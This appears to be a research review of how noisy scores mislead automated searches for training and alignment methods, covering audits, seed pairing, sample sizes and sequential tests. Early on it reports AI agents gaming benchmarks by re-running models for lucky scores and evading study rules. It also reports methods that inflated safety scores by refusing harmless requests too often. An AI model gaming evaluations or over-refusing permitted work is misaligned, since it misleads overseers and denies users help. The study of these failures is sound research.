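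The researchers tested how much the order mattered for two of the failures. They picked methods from the bottom, lower part, middle and top of each leaderboard, excluding any that failed the check on general abilities or had a score of zero. They then ran 100 audits of each method:

| Position on the leaderboard | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
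| Bottom | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The method in the middle of the leaderboard did about as well as the winner. For deception, the winner's audit score was 0.2 points worse than the middle method's, but the 95 percent margin for this difference is about ±0.9 points, so either method could be safer. For prompt injection, the middle method improved by 6.2 points and the winner by 6.6.

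The lowest-ranked method for deception is an example of false acceptance. Its score on the search benchmarks was slightly above zero, so a rule that keeps any improvement would have kept it. In the audit, it made the model significantly worse than no training did.

These results suggest that the search was better at removing poor methods than at ordering good ones. The researchers' explanations are tentative, because they audited only four methods for each of two failures. The benchmarks may stop being informative once a method does reasonably well on them. Small models with half an hour of training may have little room left to improve. Better methods may also keep bringing benefits, but too slowly for this test to detect. Noise could also contribute.

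Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitoring system flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of these the agent re-ran the same model hoping for a higher score. One agent described this as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". A lucky re-run of a method that already worked well reached the top three for the failure it targeted, but no re-run became the reported winner. In the other 13 cases, agents tried to get around the study's rules in other ways, and none of these methods reached a top three.

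Excluding the 26 re-runs does not remove selection on noise. A method that makes a small, useless change to an earlier one gets another chance at a lucky score, just as a re-run does, even if the agent expects the change to help. The searches contained many similar methods. For sycophancy, 98 percent of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers.

### Winners that fit only one benchmark

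The searches worked less well when they had only one benchmark to improve. Chen, Wen and Kirchner ran a team of agents on a single prompt-injection benchmark, then tested the winning method on the two other benchmarks from the original search. The method closed 70.9 percent of the gap on the prompt-injection benchmark but only 2.0 percent on one of the others. On the third, the trained model did worse than the untrained one by 11.9 percent of the gap.

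They repeated the experiment with jailbreaks, using three teams of eight agents. Each team tried to improve a different benchmark:

| Benchmark used in the search | Gap closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

On the tests that each team had not seen, the average change in its winner's score was within 0.03 of zero. Scores rose on one of these tests and fell on the other two. The teams had trained and scored 453 methods between them, so they did not fail for lack of candidates. They scored each method on one benchmark, and more searching improved the winners' results on that benchmark.

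Searches with several benchmarks gave more encouraging results, but these do not show how many benchmarks are enough. The researchers could not predict which single benchmark would lead to methods that worked elsewhere, and they recommend using as many as possible.

### Safety at the expense of other abilities

A method also had to pass tests of general knowledge (300 questions), school maths (200) and following instructions (200). The researchers rejected a method only if its 95 percent interval on one of the tests lay entirely below the untrained model's interval.

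This check misses large losses. With 200 questions and a score near 70 percent, each interval extends about 6.4 points either way, so two intervals stop overlapping only when the scores are almost 13 points apart. Chen, Wen and Kirchner estimate that a method could lose roughly 11 to 13 points and still pass. They say the check rules out a collapse but does not show that abilities are unchanged.

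All ten winning methods lowered the models' instruction-following scores, five of them by 9.5 to 12.0 points. The winner for reward hacking also lost 10 points in maths. Under the study's rule, each drop was small enough to be noise. But if the methods had no real effect on instruction following, ten independent comparisons would all come out negative only about once in 1,000 times. These comparisons were not fully independent, since they used the same prompts and only five different models, but the pattern still suggests that the methods make models worse at following instructions.

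The search may even have favoured such losses. If methods can gain safety by giving up some ability to follow instructions, the method with the highest safety score among those that pass will tend to be near the limit. This could explain the large drops, although the researchers did not test it.

This trade-off was clearer in two searches, each lasting a week, on models with 32 and 72 billion weights. Each search used 12 agents with eight GPUs apiece. The agents tried to improve ten kinds of behaviour at once, and each trained model went through 548 audit conversations. The researchers rejected models that had become significantly more likely to refuse harmless requests.

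On the smaller of these models, the best accepted method scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. The score rises with both the number of behaviours that improve and the share of each gap closed. Of 73 rejections, 69 involved too many refusals. On the larger model, 12 rejected methods scored higher than the winner, and all 12 refused harmless requests too often. Without the check for excessive refusals, the searches would have selected models that looked much safer partly because they were less helpful.

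The winners only just passed the safety check. For the 32-billion-weight model, the average refusal rating rose from 1.01 to 1.05 on a scale from 1 to 10, and the lower end of its interval was at the permitted limit. For the 72-billion-weight model, the interval was within the limit by only 0.001. These increases are small, but selection bias can affect a safety check as it affects the main score. A method close to the limit may pass because its refusal rating happened to be low in that audit.

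Improving one of the ten behaviours did not generally require making another worse. About a third of the methods for the smaller model and more than half of those for the larger one improved all ten. The main conflict was between the safety scores as a group and the model's willingness to help.

### An early version of Claude Opus 4.8

Chen, Wen and Kirchner also tested whether a weaker model could find alignment training for a stronger one. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method.

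In about 60 hours, it tried more than 50 solutions. The best closed 65 percent of the safety gap, compared with 72 percent for the released version of Opus 4.8. That solution used about 2,400 training examples from simple templates and public datasets. Published alignment training for other models has used far more data, including roughly 300,000 preference comparisons for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat.

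This is stronger evidence about production models than the April trial on Sonnet 4, where the improvement was within the noise. But the 65 percent is the best result on the same kind of Petri audit that guided the search, and the study reports no held-out test of the winning solution. In the experiments on small models, Petri was an independent test because the agents had optimized other benchmarks.

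The solution used little data, and Anthropic describes it as roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production alignment procedure. The two aren't directly comparable, because the audit covered only ten failures and production training has to deal with others too. The starting model had also already learned some of the desired behaviour. The result shows that a small dataset can greatly improve these scores, but not that it could replace the rest of the training.

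### From better scores to safer models

The researchers' case for automation is strongest when an alignment failure has good tests. A benchmark can score hundreds of methods without a person evaluating the argument for each one, and the agents cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the GPUs for training. Wen, Qiu and colleagues conclude that automated research on problems with measurable outcomes is already practical. Chen, Wen and Kirchner claim only that it may soon be practical for well-characterized alignment failures. The held-out results and audits are evidence that agents can find useful methods for such failures, but they are much weaker evidence for the exact ranking of the top methods.

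Neither study tested whether the improvements last through extensive further training. A developer may align a model and then use reinforcement learning to make it better at programming or agentic tasks. That training could weaken the earlier improvements, and by different amounts for different methods. If one method initially closes 80 percent of a safety gap but keeps only a quarter of that effect, it ends up closing 20 percent of the gap. If another closes 50 percent and keeps half of that effect, it ends up closing 25 percent. A developer who compared them right after alignment training would choose the first method, even though the second works better after further training.

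Chen, Wen and Kirchner also worry about failures that have no benchmark, either because they are new or because they were too minor in earlier models for anyone to build one. Without a benchmark, the agents have no score to improve. Other failures are slow to test because they appear only during days of work. The researchers expect that alignment could therefore improve more slowly than capabilities, which are easier to measure. A search might keep improving scores on familiar failures while less familiar ones get little attention.

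Human judgement may not reliably fill the gap. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that optimization tends to leave the mistakes human reviewers are least likely to catch, because reviewers reject the ones they notice. They also warn that people could combine individually correct results into an overconfident assessment of a model's safety. Chen, Wen and Kirchner consider their tasks safer to automate because they judge methods by benchmarks rather than human opinion. That protects against some errors of judgement, but people still have to choose the benchmarks and interpret the scores.

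Researchers at Arcadia Impact had trouble with both steps in three case studies of automated alignment research. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, they report that the agents' metrics often failed to capture the purpose of the task. A single run could also produce a couple of hundred sets of proposed code changes, full of jargon, and people who read them often misunderstood what the agents had done.

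## Ways to make selection more reliable

Noise, early stopping and stand-in tests each need a different remedy, so a team that doesn't know which one is causing its selection errors can spend its whole budget on the wrong remedy.

### Measuring the noise first

Before testing any change, a team can train the baseline several times with different seeds. This shows how large a candidate's lead has to be to exceed the noise, though it doesn't reduce the noise. Kirouane and Petrocheilos call these runs the control condition because they show how much results vary when the method stays the same. If the noise is normally distributed, ten runs give a 95 percent confidence interval for its standard deviation of 0.7 to 1.8 times the estimate, which is far narrower than the interval from three runs, the number used in their Greek experiment. Even a good estimate covers only the baseline, and Zanolini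 and Le found that some candidates were much noisier.

Jain and Linares (2026), in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy*, built this step into a search in which an AI agent tuned networks that steer a simulated spacecraft. They ran the baseline with ten seeds and accepted the agent's result only if its average over ten fresh seeds beat the baseline's by at least two standard deviations of the baseline noise. The improvements on their two problems passed easily, at 15 and 5.2 standard deviations. The same rule would be far too strict for the small gains left in a well-tuned recipe. If the baseline and the new method were equally noisy, a real gain of one standard deviation would pass only about 1 percent of the time.

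### How many runs a comparison needs

Suppose a team trains the baseline and one candidate *n* times each. The difference between the two averages has a standard error of *σ*√(2/*n*), where *σ* is the seed noise. To detect a real gain of *δ* reliably, the team needs

*n* = 2 (*c*<sub>1</sub> + *c*<sub>2</sub>)² (*σ*/*δ*)²

The constant *c*<sub>1</sub> sets the risk of false acceptance and is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 percent test. The constant *c*<sub>2</sub> sets the chance of detecting the gain, called the power, and is 0.84 for 80 percent power. Detecting a gain of one noise standard deviation then takes 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 15.7 runs per side, rounded up to 16.

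With 20 finalists, a 5 percent test for each would accept one useless candidate on average if none were any good. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5 percent by 20, which keeps the chance of even one false acceptance at or below 5 percent. For a one-sided test, *c*<sub>1</sub> rises to 2.81:

| Real gain | Runs a side, one candidate (two-sided 5%) | Runs a side, 20 finalists (one-sided 5%, corrected) |
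|---|---|---|
| 2*σ* | 4 | 7 |
| 1*σ* | 16 | 27 |
| 0.5*σ* | 63 | 107 |

These numbers are for a team that already knows *σ*. A team that has to estimate it from the same runs needs about one more run per side in the larger cases and more than that in the smallest.

Comparing two methods with 16 runs each takes 2 hours and 40 minutes on one machine if each run lasts five minutes, and 320 hours if each run lasts ten hours. Testing 20 finalists against a shared baseline, with 27 runs for each finalist and 27 for the baseline, takes 21 × 27 = 567 runs, or about two days at five minutes per run.

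Detecting an improvement takes more runs as a search goes on, because the remaining gains get smaller. *Rehearse* (2026) examines logs of agent-proposed changes in which the changes that worked improved the metric by 3.6 percent on average early in a search but only 0.3 percent later. Detecting a gain one-twelfth as large takes 144 times as many runs.

A comparison with too few runs also tends to reject good candidates, because a gain that is not statistically significant is easily mistaken for no gain. One safeguard is to report the largest gain consistent with the data. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) does this for a change to language-model training. Its 95 percent intervals rule out a loss reduction of more than 0.0049 at the smallest training budget and 0.0003 at the largest. A selector could keep running more seeds until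 the largest plausible gain is too small to matter, and only then drop the candidate.

### Sharing seeds between candidates

Pairing means training the baseline and the candidate with the same seeds and comparing them seed by seed. If a seed raises or lowers both scores, the shared effect cancels in the difference. If both scores have variance *σ*² and their correlation is *ρ*, the average difference over *n* seeds has variance 2*σ*²(1 − *ρ*)/*n*. A correlation of 0.5 therefore halves the runs needed, from 16 per side to 8.

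Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, measured correlations of 0.68 to 0.99 in a simulated economy with learned tax policies. Pairing makes no difference when the correlation is zero, and makes the comparison noisier when it is negative.

The evidence for language models is mixed. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) tested a brief warm-up on artificial text before normal training, using a model with 3 billion weights and three seeds. The baseline's average score ranged from 54.0 to 54.5 across seeds, but the gain over the baseline with the same seed ranged only from 1.7 to 1.9. This is consistent with pairing runs by seed reducing noise, though three seeds are too few to estimate the correlation between paired scores.

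Matching the seeds of two runs may not make their comparison much more reliable. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the standard deviation of the loss for a model with 300 million weights was 0.0082 when both the initial weights and the data order varied, 0.0076 with the data order fixed, and 0.0072 with the initial weights fixed. Sharing only one of the two would therefore remove little noise. Small differences early in training seem to grow until the runs are nearly unrelated, and a change to the recipe could have the same effect even when both seeds match. A team can check by computing the correlation between the losses of its first few pairs of runs.

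### Fresh runs for the finalists

Rerunning a selected candidate with new seeds removes most of the winner's curse, provided that the team leaves out the score that got the candidate selected. Averaging that score with four new ones would keep a fifth of its upward bias. Choosing the best of several finalists by their new scores brings back a small part of the bias. If five equally good finalists get ten new runs each, the highest average score overstates that finalist's quality by about 0.37*σ*, compared with 2.5*σ* for the best of 100 single runs.

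Retraining with new random seeds can also change which configuration does best. In both of Jain and Linares's problems, the configuration with the best single run did worse than another when retrained this way. On the spacecraft-docking task, where lower scores are better, a narrow network scored 0.33 during the search but averaged 0.61 over ten new seeds. A wider network averaged 0.38 and varied much less. In *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026), a larger training set gave a statistically significant improvement with one seed, but the improvement disappeared when the team retrained with three others.

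New seeds test only one implementation of an idea, and the idea may do worse when someone implements it again, for example in the code for a larger model. In *The Implementation Lottery* (Ning, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote many independent programs for the same ideas on small classification tasks. With two kinds of agent, the selected programs beat the baseline by 0.48 and 0.80 percentage points on a new split of the data, but fresh implementations of the same ideas beat it by only 0.10 and 0.35 points. A few tasks account for most of this difference, which was about 0.03 points for the median task.

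To judge the idea itself, a team has to pay for new implementations as well as new seeds. Ning and colleagues use a standard formula for the best number of seeds per implementation:

*K* = (seed noise / variation between implementations) × √(cost of an implementation / cost of a run)

If results vary twice as much between implementations as between seeds, and writing an implementation costs as much as 16 runs, the best number of seeds per implementation, *K*, is ½ × √16 = 2. At the measured costs, one seed per implementation was best.

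### Tests that stay valid under constant checking

The sample-size formula requires the team to fix the number of runs in advance. Stopping as soon as the result looks significant raises the false-positive rate. If a team applies an ordinary 5 percent test at ten evenly spaced points and stops at the first success, a useless candidate passes about 19 percent of the time.

*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) adapts a betting test that allows checking after every result. The current version and the candidate answer the same questions, and the test ignores questions that both get right or both get wrong. If the candidate is no better, its chance of winning each remaining question is at most one half. The test starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and bets half the current stake on the candidate each time, so a win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss multiplies it by 0.5. It accepts the candidate if the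 stake reaches 20.

If the candidate is useless, this is at best a fair game, so the expected stake never rises above 1. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the stake ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, no matter how often anyone checks. A strong candidate can pass with as few as eight wins in a row, which raise the stake to 1.5<sup>8</sup>, or about 26.

ZayxShawn tried the test on agents that rewrite their own instructions, using Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion weights. A greedy rule kept every rewrite that scored higher on 40 maths questions. When no large improvement was available, it accepted 13 to 21 rewrites per run, and 72 to 100 percent of these brought no improvement in an audit on 120 other questions. With the greedy rule, the smallest model lost 4.9 percentage points of accuracy. PACE accepted less than one rewrite per run and left accuracy almost unchanged.

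With so few real improvements to find, most acceptances were bound to be false, so ZayxShawn also planted a harmful instruction whose removal was a large, known improvement. The greedy rule accepted that improvement, but 30 to 42 percent of its acceptances were false. PACE accepted only the real improvement. An ordinary paired test with a fixed number of questions did the same, so the experiment supports using a statistical test more than it supports PACE in particular. PACE's advantage is that it can stop early, and it used about 18 percent fewer evaluations than the greedy rule.

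However, PACE can reject small real gains. When removing the planted instruction was worth only about 18 points, PACE kept 14 of them on average. This is partly because it bets half its stake on every question, so the stake tends to shrink unless the candidate wins more than about 63 percent of the decisive questions. A candidate that wins 60 percent is clearly better but would usually fail. Betting a fifth of the stake instead would let it pass after roughly 150 decisive questions.

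Liu and Long (2026), in *Masked Erosion*, measured a similar loss with an ordinary paired test at the 5 percent level. The test accepted a real gain of 7.5 points in only 8 percent of decisions, compared with 96 percent for a greedy rule. They also found that significance testing does not protect properties the score doesn't measure. A change that raises the score by worsening an unmeasured property passes more easily with a larger test, because the gain in score is real.

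PACE limits the risk of false acceptance for each candidate separately, so 100 useless candidates could still produce about five false acceptances. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) instead gives each new change a smaller share of one fixed error allowance, so the limit holds however long the search runs. Later changes therefore need stronger evidence, even though the available gains are shrinking.

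*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) compared such rules in six settings where agents edited their own prompts, memory and workflow. Two rules limited the chance of any false acceptance in the whole search. One of them never accepted a change, and the other accepted three in all its runs. PACE accepted 4 to 16 percent of the real improvements, and the greedy rule accepted 38 to 60 percent. About 46 percent of the greedy rule's acceptances brought no improvement, but it still ended with a higher score than PACE in four of the six settings.

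The researchers' own method, TRUST, limits the expected share of accepted changes that do serious harm. It had the highest average gain, 24.8 points, compared with 23.6 for the greedy rule and 22.4 for PACE. False acceptances evidently reduce the average gain only slightly when real improvements are large and common.

None of these experiments changed the models' weights. A betting test that compares training recipes would have to count each new pair of training runs as one bet, because extra questions can't average out seed noise. It would need at least eight pairs, and about 21 on average to detect a gain of one standard deviation of the noise.

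### Cutting later and finishing the decay

Crossing curves call for longer runs before the first cut. The successive-halving example with 81 candidates shows the cost. Suppose the program skips the earliest cuts, trains every candidate to the first one that remains, and then continues as before:

| First cut after | Total epochs if runs resume |
|---|---|
| 1 epoch | 297 |
| 3 epochs | 405 |
| 9 epochs | 837 |
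| 27 epochs | 2,241 |
| 81 epochs (no early cut) | 6,561 |

Waiting until epoch 3 to drop candidates adds about a third to the compute required and keeps those that recover by then. Each further delay adds much more compute. Even a later cut would still drop a candidate that takes the lead only near the end of the full run.

If every short run completes its own learning-rate decay, selection no longer penalizes the candidates that benefit most from that decay. But a run that has already lowered its learning rate is a poor starting point for longer training. The program can restart the surviving candidates from scratch at each stage, which raises the total training in the example from 297 to 405 epochs.

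If the schedule holds the learning rate constant until a final decay, another option takes less compute. The program saves the model, runs a short decay on a copy to get a score, and continues training the original at the high rate. If each of the four early scoring decays is a fifth as long as the training before it, together they add about 65 epochs. Neither option reveals advantages that appear only with more data.

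### Training some of the rejected candidates

A program can measure false rejections by training a few randomly chosen rejects to the end. For example, the search that trains 81 candidates for one epoch and keeps three could also fully train ten of the 78 rejects. If one of those ten beats the winner, early ranking has failed in this search.

If none of the ten runs beats the winner, that is only limited evidence that the search chose well. If 18 of the 78 were better than the winner, a random sample of ten would still miss all of them about 6 percent of the time. The ten extra runs also take 800 epochs, more than twice the 321 that the search takes.

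Training a sample of rejected candidates to completion makes more sense as an occasional check on a procedure that a team uses repeatedly than as part of every search. Sampling only candidates just below the cutoff would find mistakes sooner but would provide little information about those further down. The complete training curves can also serve as the examples needed by the prediction methods that Lin and colleagues tested.

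### Larger models and unseen tests

A team has to test the finalists on something closer to the real target to find errors caused by model size or the choice of metric. The Lion search filtered candidates through progressively larger tasks, and Anthropic's studies used held-out benchmarks. If the training text grows in proportion to the model, a model four times larger needs 16 times the compute, so a team can test only a few finalists this way. Testing them at two larger sizes shows whether a lead is growing or shrinking. These tests don't recover candidates that were wrongly rejected in the small runs.

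The confirmation test also has to be separate from the search. *The Greatness of Science Cannot Be Planned* (2026) observes that most automated research systems use one score both to guide the search and to certify its result. It recommends the approach used in fuzz testing, which looks for software bugs by trying large numbers of generated inputs. In fuzz testing, an easily computed signal guides the search, and a separate, protected check determines what counts as a discovery.

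A confirmation set becomes less reliable with repeated use. If a team tries ten candidates on it and reports the best score, the winner's curse inflates that score again. The set also stops being independent if the team looks at the results before designing the next candidate. Replacing the set requires new test questions, and sometimes new human work.

TRUST is meant to make the supply of questions last longer by requiring stronger evidence from questions it has used before. The user must choose how much stronger the evidence has to be, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine the right value from the data.

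### Three leaders that failed confirmation

*Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, November 2026) provides an unusually complete record of screening and confirmation. The record covers changes to the instructions, editing method and workflow of a small coding agent that repairs software. None of these were changes to the agent's training, but the problem of picking the best option from noisy scores is the same.

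Nguyen ran three rounds. In each, Nguyen first tested two to five variants and the unchanged agent on 48 tasks, twice per task, then compared the best variant with the unchanged agent on 72 or 128 other tasks, four times per task. Under a rule fixed beforehand, the variant passed only if it gained at least 3.45 percentage points with a one-sided *p*-value of at most 0.025 and met some other conditions.

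| Round | Variants screened | Lead in the screen | Gain on new tasks | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | +6.2 points | −0.35 points | 0.60 |
| 2 | 2 | +1.0 points | −0.39 points | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | +5.2 points | +4.10 points | 0.04 |

None of the three passed. Nguyen calculates that if all variants had been as good as the baseline, the best of five would still have led by 2.4 points on average, and the best of two by 1.2 points. Leads as large as those in the table would have occurred by chance 9, 59 and 10 percent of the time.

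All five variants beat the baseline in the first round. This is weaker evidence that some of them helped than it seems, because all five were compared with the same baseline score, which was the lowest of the three that the unchanged agent got on these tasks.

The third variant may have been wrongly rejected. Its gain was 2.9 times the standard deviation of the run-to-run noise, so it probably was better on those 128 tasks. But the pass rule required evidence that the gain would carry over to other software projects, and much of the gain came from three of the 19 projects tested. Nguyen had estimated that a confirmation of this size would detect a true gain of 3.45 points only about half the time.

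Ranking the variants reliably in the screen would have taken about 830 runs per variant instead of 96, more than the 512 per side in the largest confirmation. Nguyen therefore recommends using small screens to catch broken variants and choose a candidate, and putting most of the effort into confirmation.

Test tasks were also running out. The experiments had used 479 of the 579 usable tasks, and 68 of the remaining 100 came from one project. The last two confirmations had already used the same 128 tasks, and Nguyen had built the third variant after seeing the result of the second round.

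### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a team can afford 100 short runs. It screens some number of candidates with one run each, then trains the leader and the baseline equally often with fresh seeds. It adopts the leader only if these new runs pass a one-sided 5 percent test. The candidates' true effects on the loss average zero, with a standard deviation of 0.02, and the team knows the seed noise. The table gives the approximate average reduction in loss, counting zero when the leader fails the test:

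| Candidates screened | Confirmation runs (both sides) | Noise 0.01 | Noise 0.02 | Noise 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 92 | 8 | 0.044 | 0.029 | 0.008 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.043 | 0.033 | 0.013 |
| 60 | 40 | 0.041 | 0.032 | 0.016 |
| 40 | 60 | 0.039 | 0.030 | 0.017 |
| 20 | 80 | 0.033 | 0.026 | 0.016 |

The best number of confirmation runs is about 8 when the noise is 0.01, 26 when it is 0.02 and 56 when it is 0.04. The gain changes little near the best split, so a rough estimate of the noise is good enough, but a badly wrong one can halve the gain. This happens when the noise is 0.04 and a team keeps only 8 runs for confirmation, which is too few to confirm most good leaders. Even with the best split, the leader fails confirmation almost half the time.

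Confirmation is not always worth the compute. At the highest noise level, a team that screened 100 candidates and adopted the leader without confirming it would gain 0.022 on average, more than with any split in the table, but would end up with a recipe worse than the baseline about 11 percent of the time. The unconfirmed leader does well on average because the average candidate is harmless. If the average candidate raised the loss by 0.04, the unconfirmed leader would be about 0.018 worse than the baseline on average. Hu and Tang found that most rewrites of an instruction were harmful, so some agents may face conditions closer to the second case.

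Searches over prompts involve the same trade-off. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?*, use 16 of 250 model calls to measure the noise, then choose how many questions to score each prompt on. Using 10 questions per prompt leaves enough calls for 11 rounds of search, while using 25 leaves enough for only four. Their method had the highest average score on all five models tested, though it also included a new way of rewriting prompts, which may explain part of its lead. The best split can also depend on the search method. *Evolution or Illusion?* (2026) found that different strategies needed different splits between repeated searches and longer ones, and that the leading strategy on one maths task was different with 40 repeats than with 1.

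Longer confirmation runs also change how the budget should be divided between screening and confirmation. If each confirmation run takes ten times the compute of a screening run, the best plan at the lowest noise level is to screen 60 candidates, then run the leader and the baseline twice each. Confirmation then takes 40 percent of the budget instead of 8, and the average gain falls only from 0.044 to 0.040. The longer runs let the team test the leader at a length where some crossings will already have happened.
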